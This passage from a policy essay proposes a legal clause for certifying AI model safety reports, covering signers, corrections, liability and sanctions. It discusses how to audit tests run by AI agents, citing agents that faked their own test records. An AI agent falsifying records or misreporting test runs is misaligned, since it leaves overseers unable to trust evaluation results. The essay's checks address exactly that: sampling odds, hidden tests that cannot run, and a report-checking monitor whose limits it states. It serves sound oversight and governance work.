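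Reasonable checking of agent-run tests would include four things:

- Someone compares every planned test with logs from the testing infrastructure. The agents must have no power to alter these logs, since OpenAI's agents faked some of their own records in July.
- Someone reads a random sample of transcripts. Five from each test would usually be enough to show that the test ran, but not to find occasional fakes. If 5 per cent of a test's transcripts were faked, a sample of five would have only a 23 per cent chance of including one. A sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance.
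- The company sometimes includes a test that cannot run, without telling the agent, to see whether the agent reports the failure.
- A person reruns at least one of the tests for the gravest dangers.

A second AI system could help with the reading. Yang and colleagues built one that compares a report with the agent's records. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points better than simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims. It would be a sensible first pass, especially for thousands of transcripts, but it can't detect a lie if the records are fake. A signer who relied on it should say so.

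### A model clause

The following clause applies these choices to model reports. It is a starting point for lawmakers, and each part has a serious objection.

Two people must sign a certificate before a developer publishes a model report: an executive with the power to delay the release, and the head of safety evaluation, who may not also run research or product development. Anyone who supplies a fact signs for that fact only. The ban on false statements covers all staff and contractors, whether or not they sign.

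The head of safety could be blamed for a release they had no power to stop. The executive's signature reduces that risk, as would a right to refuse to sign and record the reasons. The European code also favours separating risk monitoring from research and product work, but it makes allowances for small companies, where one person may do both.

The certificate lists every planned test, whether it finished, and which version of the model it ran on. It also lists when each safeguard described in the report was active, what outside reviewers could see, and every result the signers know of that counts against the report's risk rating. The signers do not certify that the model is safe.

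A company could run twelve weak tests and certify them truthfully. The most dangerous error in a model report may well be a bad judgement, which this clause does not cover and only rules about test quality can address. The fixed list does at least make it harder to avoid liability by saying less.

> Each signer of the certificate states what they checked and whom they relied on. A named person outside the evaluation team compares every listed test with records that neither the team nor its AI agents can alter. The certificate also identifies any work by AI agents that no person checked.

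Lawyers would soon write a standard paragraph to meet this requirement, and signers would stop thinking about it. Random inspections of the underlying records would help, but they need a regulator with technical staff and access to the company's systems. Without that staff and access, the requirement would mostly produce paperwork.

> **Corrections.** Anyone who signed for or supplied a fact and learns that it was wrong must tell the compliance office within two working days. The company must publish a notice within five more working days, even if it is still investigating. A signer who was reckless but did not lie pays no fine if they report the error before anyone else finds it.

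A careless signer could sign without checking, get the model released on time, and report the error a month later without a personal penalty. That is a real weakness, but without some protection the signer would have a reason never to report the error. The company should not get this protection, because it keeps the profit from the early release. The five days match the time the European code allows for giving the AI Office an updated report. California lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more, but does not require it.

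> **State of mind.** A signer is liable for a false statement of fact if they knew it was false, deliberately avoided confirming that, or signed without following up a specific warning about the statement or its source. Anyone else is liable only if they knew it was false or deliberately avoided confirming that. For a risk judgement or forecast, a person is liable only if they did not hold the stated view or knowingly left out a contrary result. Only the company is liable for other carelessness.

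Senior staff at a large developer receive hundreds of alerts and messages a week, and with hindsight an investigator could nearly always find one that looks like a warning. Requiring the warning to be specific reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. A message that "evals are a mess this month" shouldn't count, but a team's correction to its own earlier summary should.

> **Sanctions.** A reckless signer repays any bonus tied to the release and pays a fine. A person who lied or was deliberately ignorant may also be banned from safety and management jobs at large developers for up to five years. A ban requires a hearing and clear and convincing evidence. Prosecutors may charge anyone who lies to the regulator or destroys records to hide a lie. The company may not reimburse fines.

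The penalties most likely to deter a dishonest executive also require the strongest evidence. A regulator without that evidence would settle for a fine for recklessness, which the earlier deterrence example suggests may be too small to deter anyone. Making bans easier to impose would catch more executives who lied, but it would also end the careers of more honest people.

In the invented case, it also looks unfair that the engineer could be punished more severely than the head of safety, who had more power over the release. Before anyone signs a certificate, the engineer has lied and could face a ban, while the head of safety has only been reckless. The regulator could reduce the engineer's penalty in return for evidence. If the head of safety then certified that they had compared all twelve tests with the logs, they would also have lied and could face the same ban.
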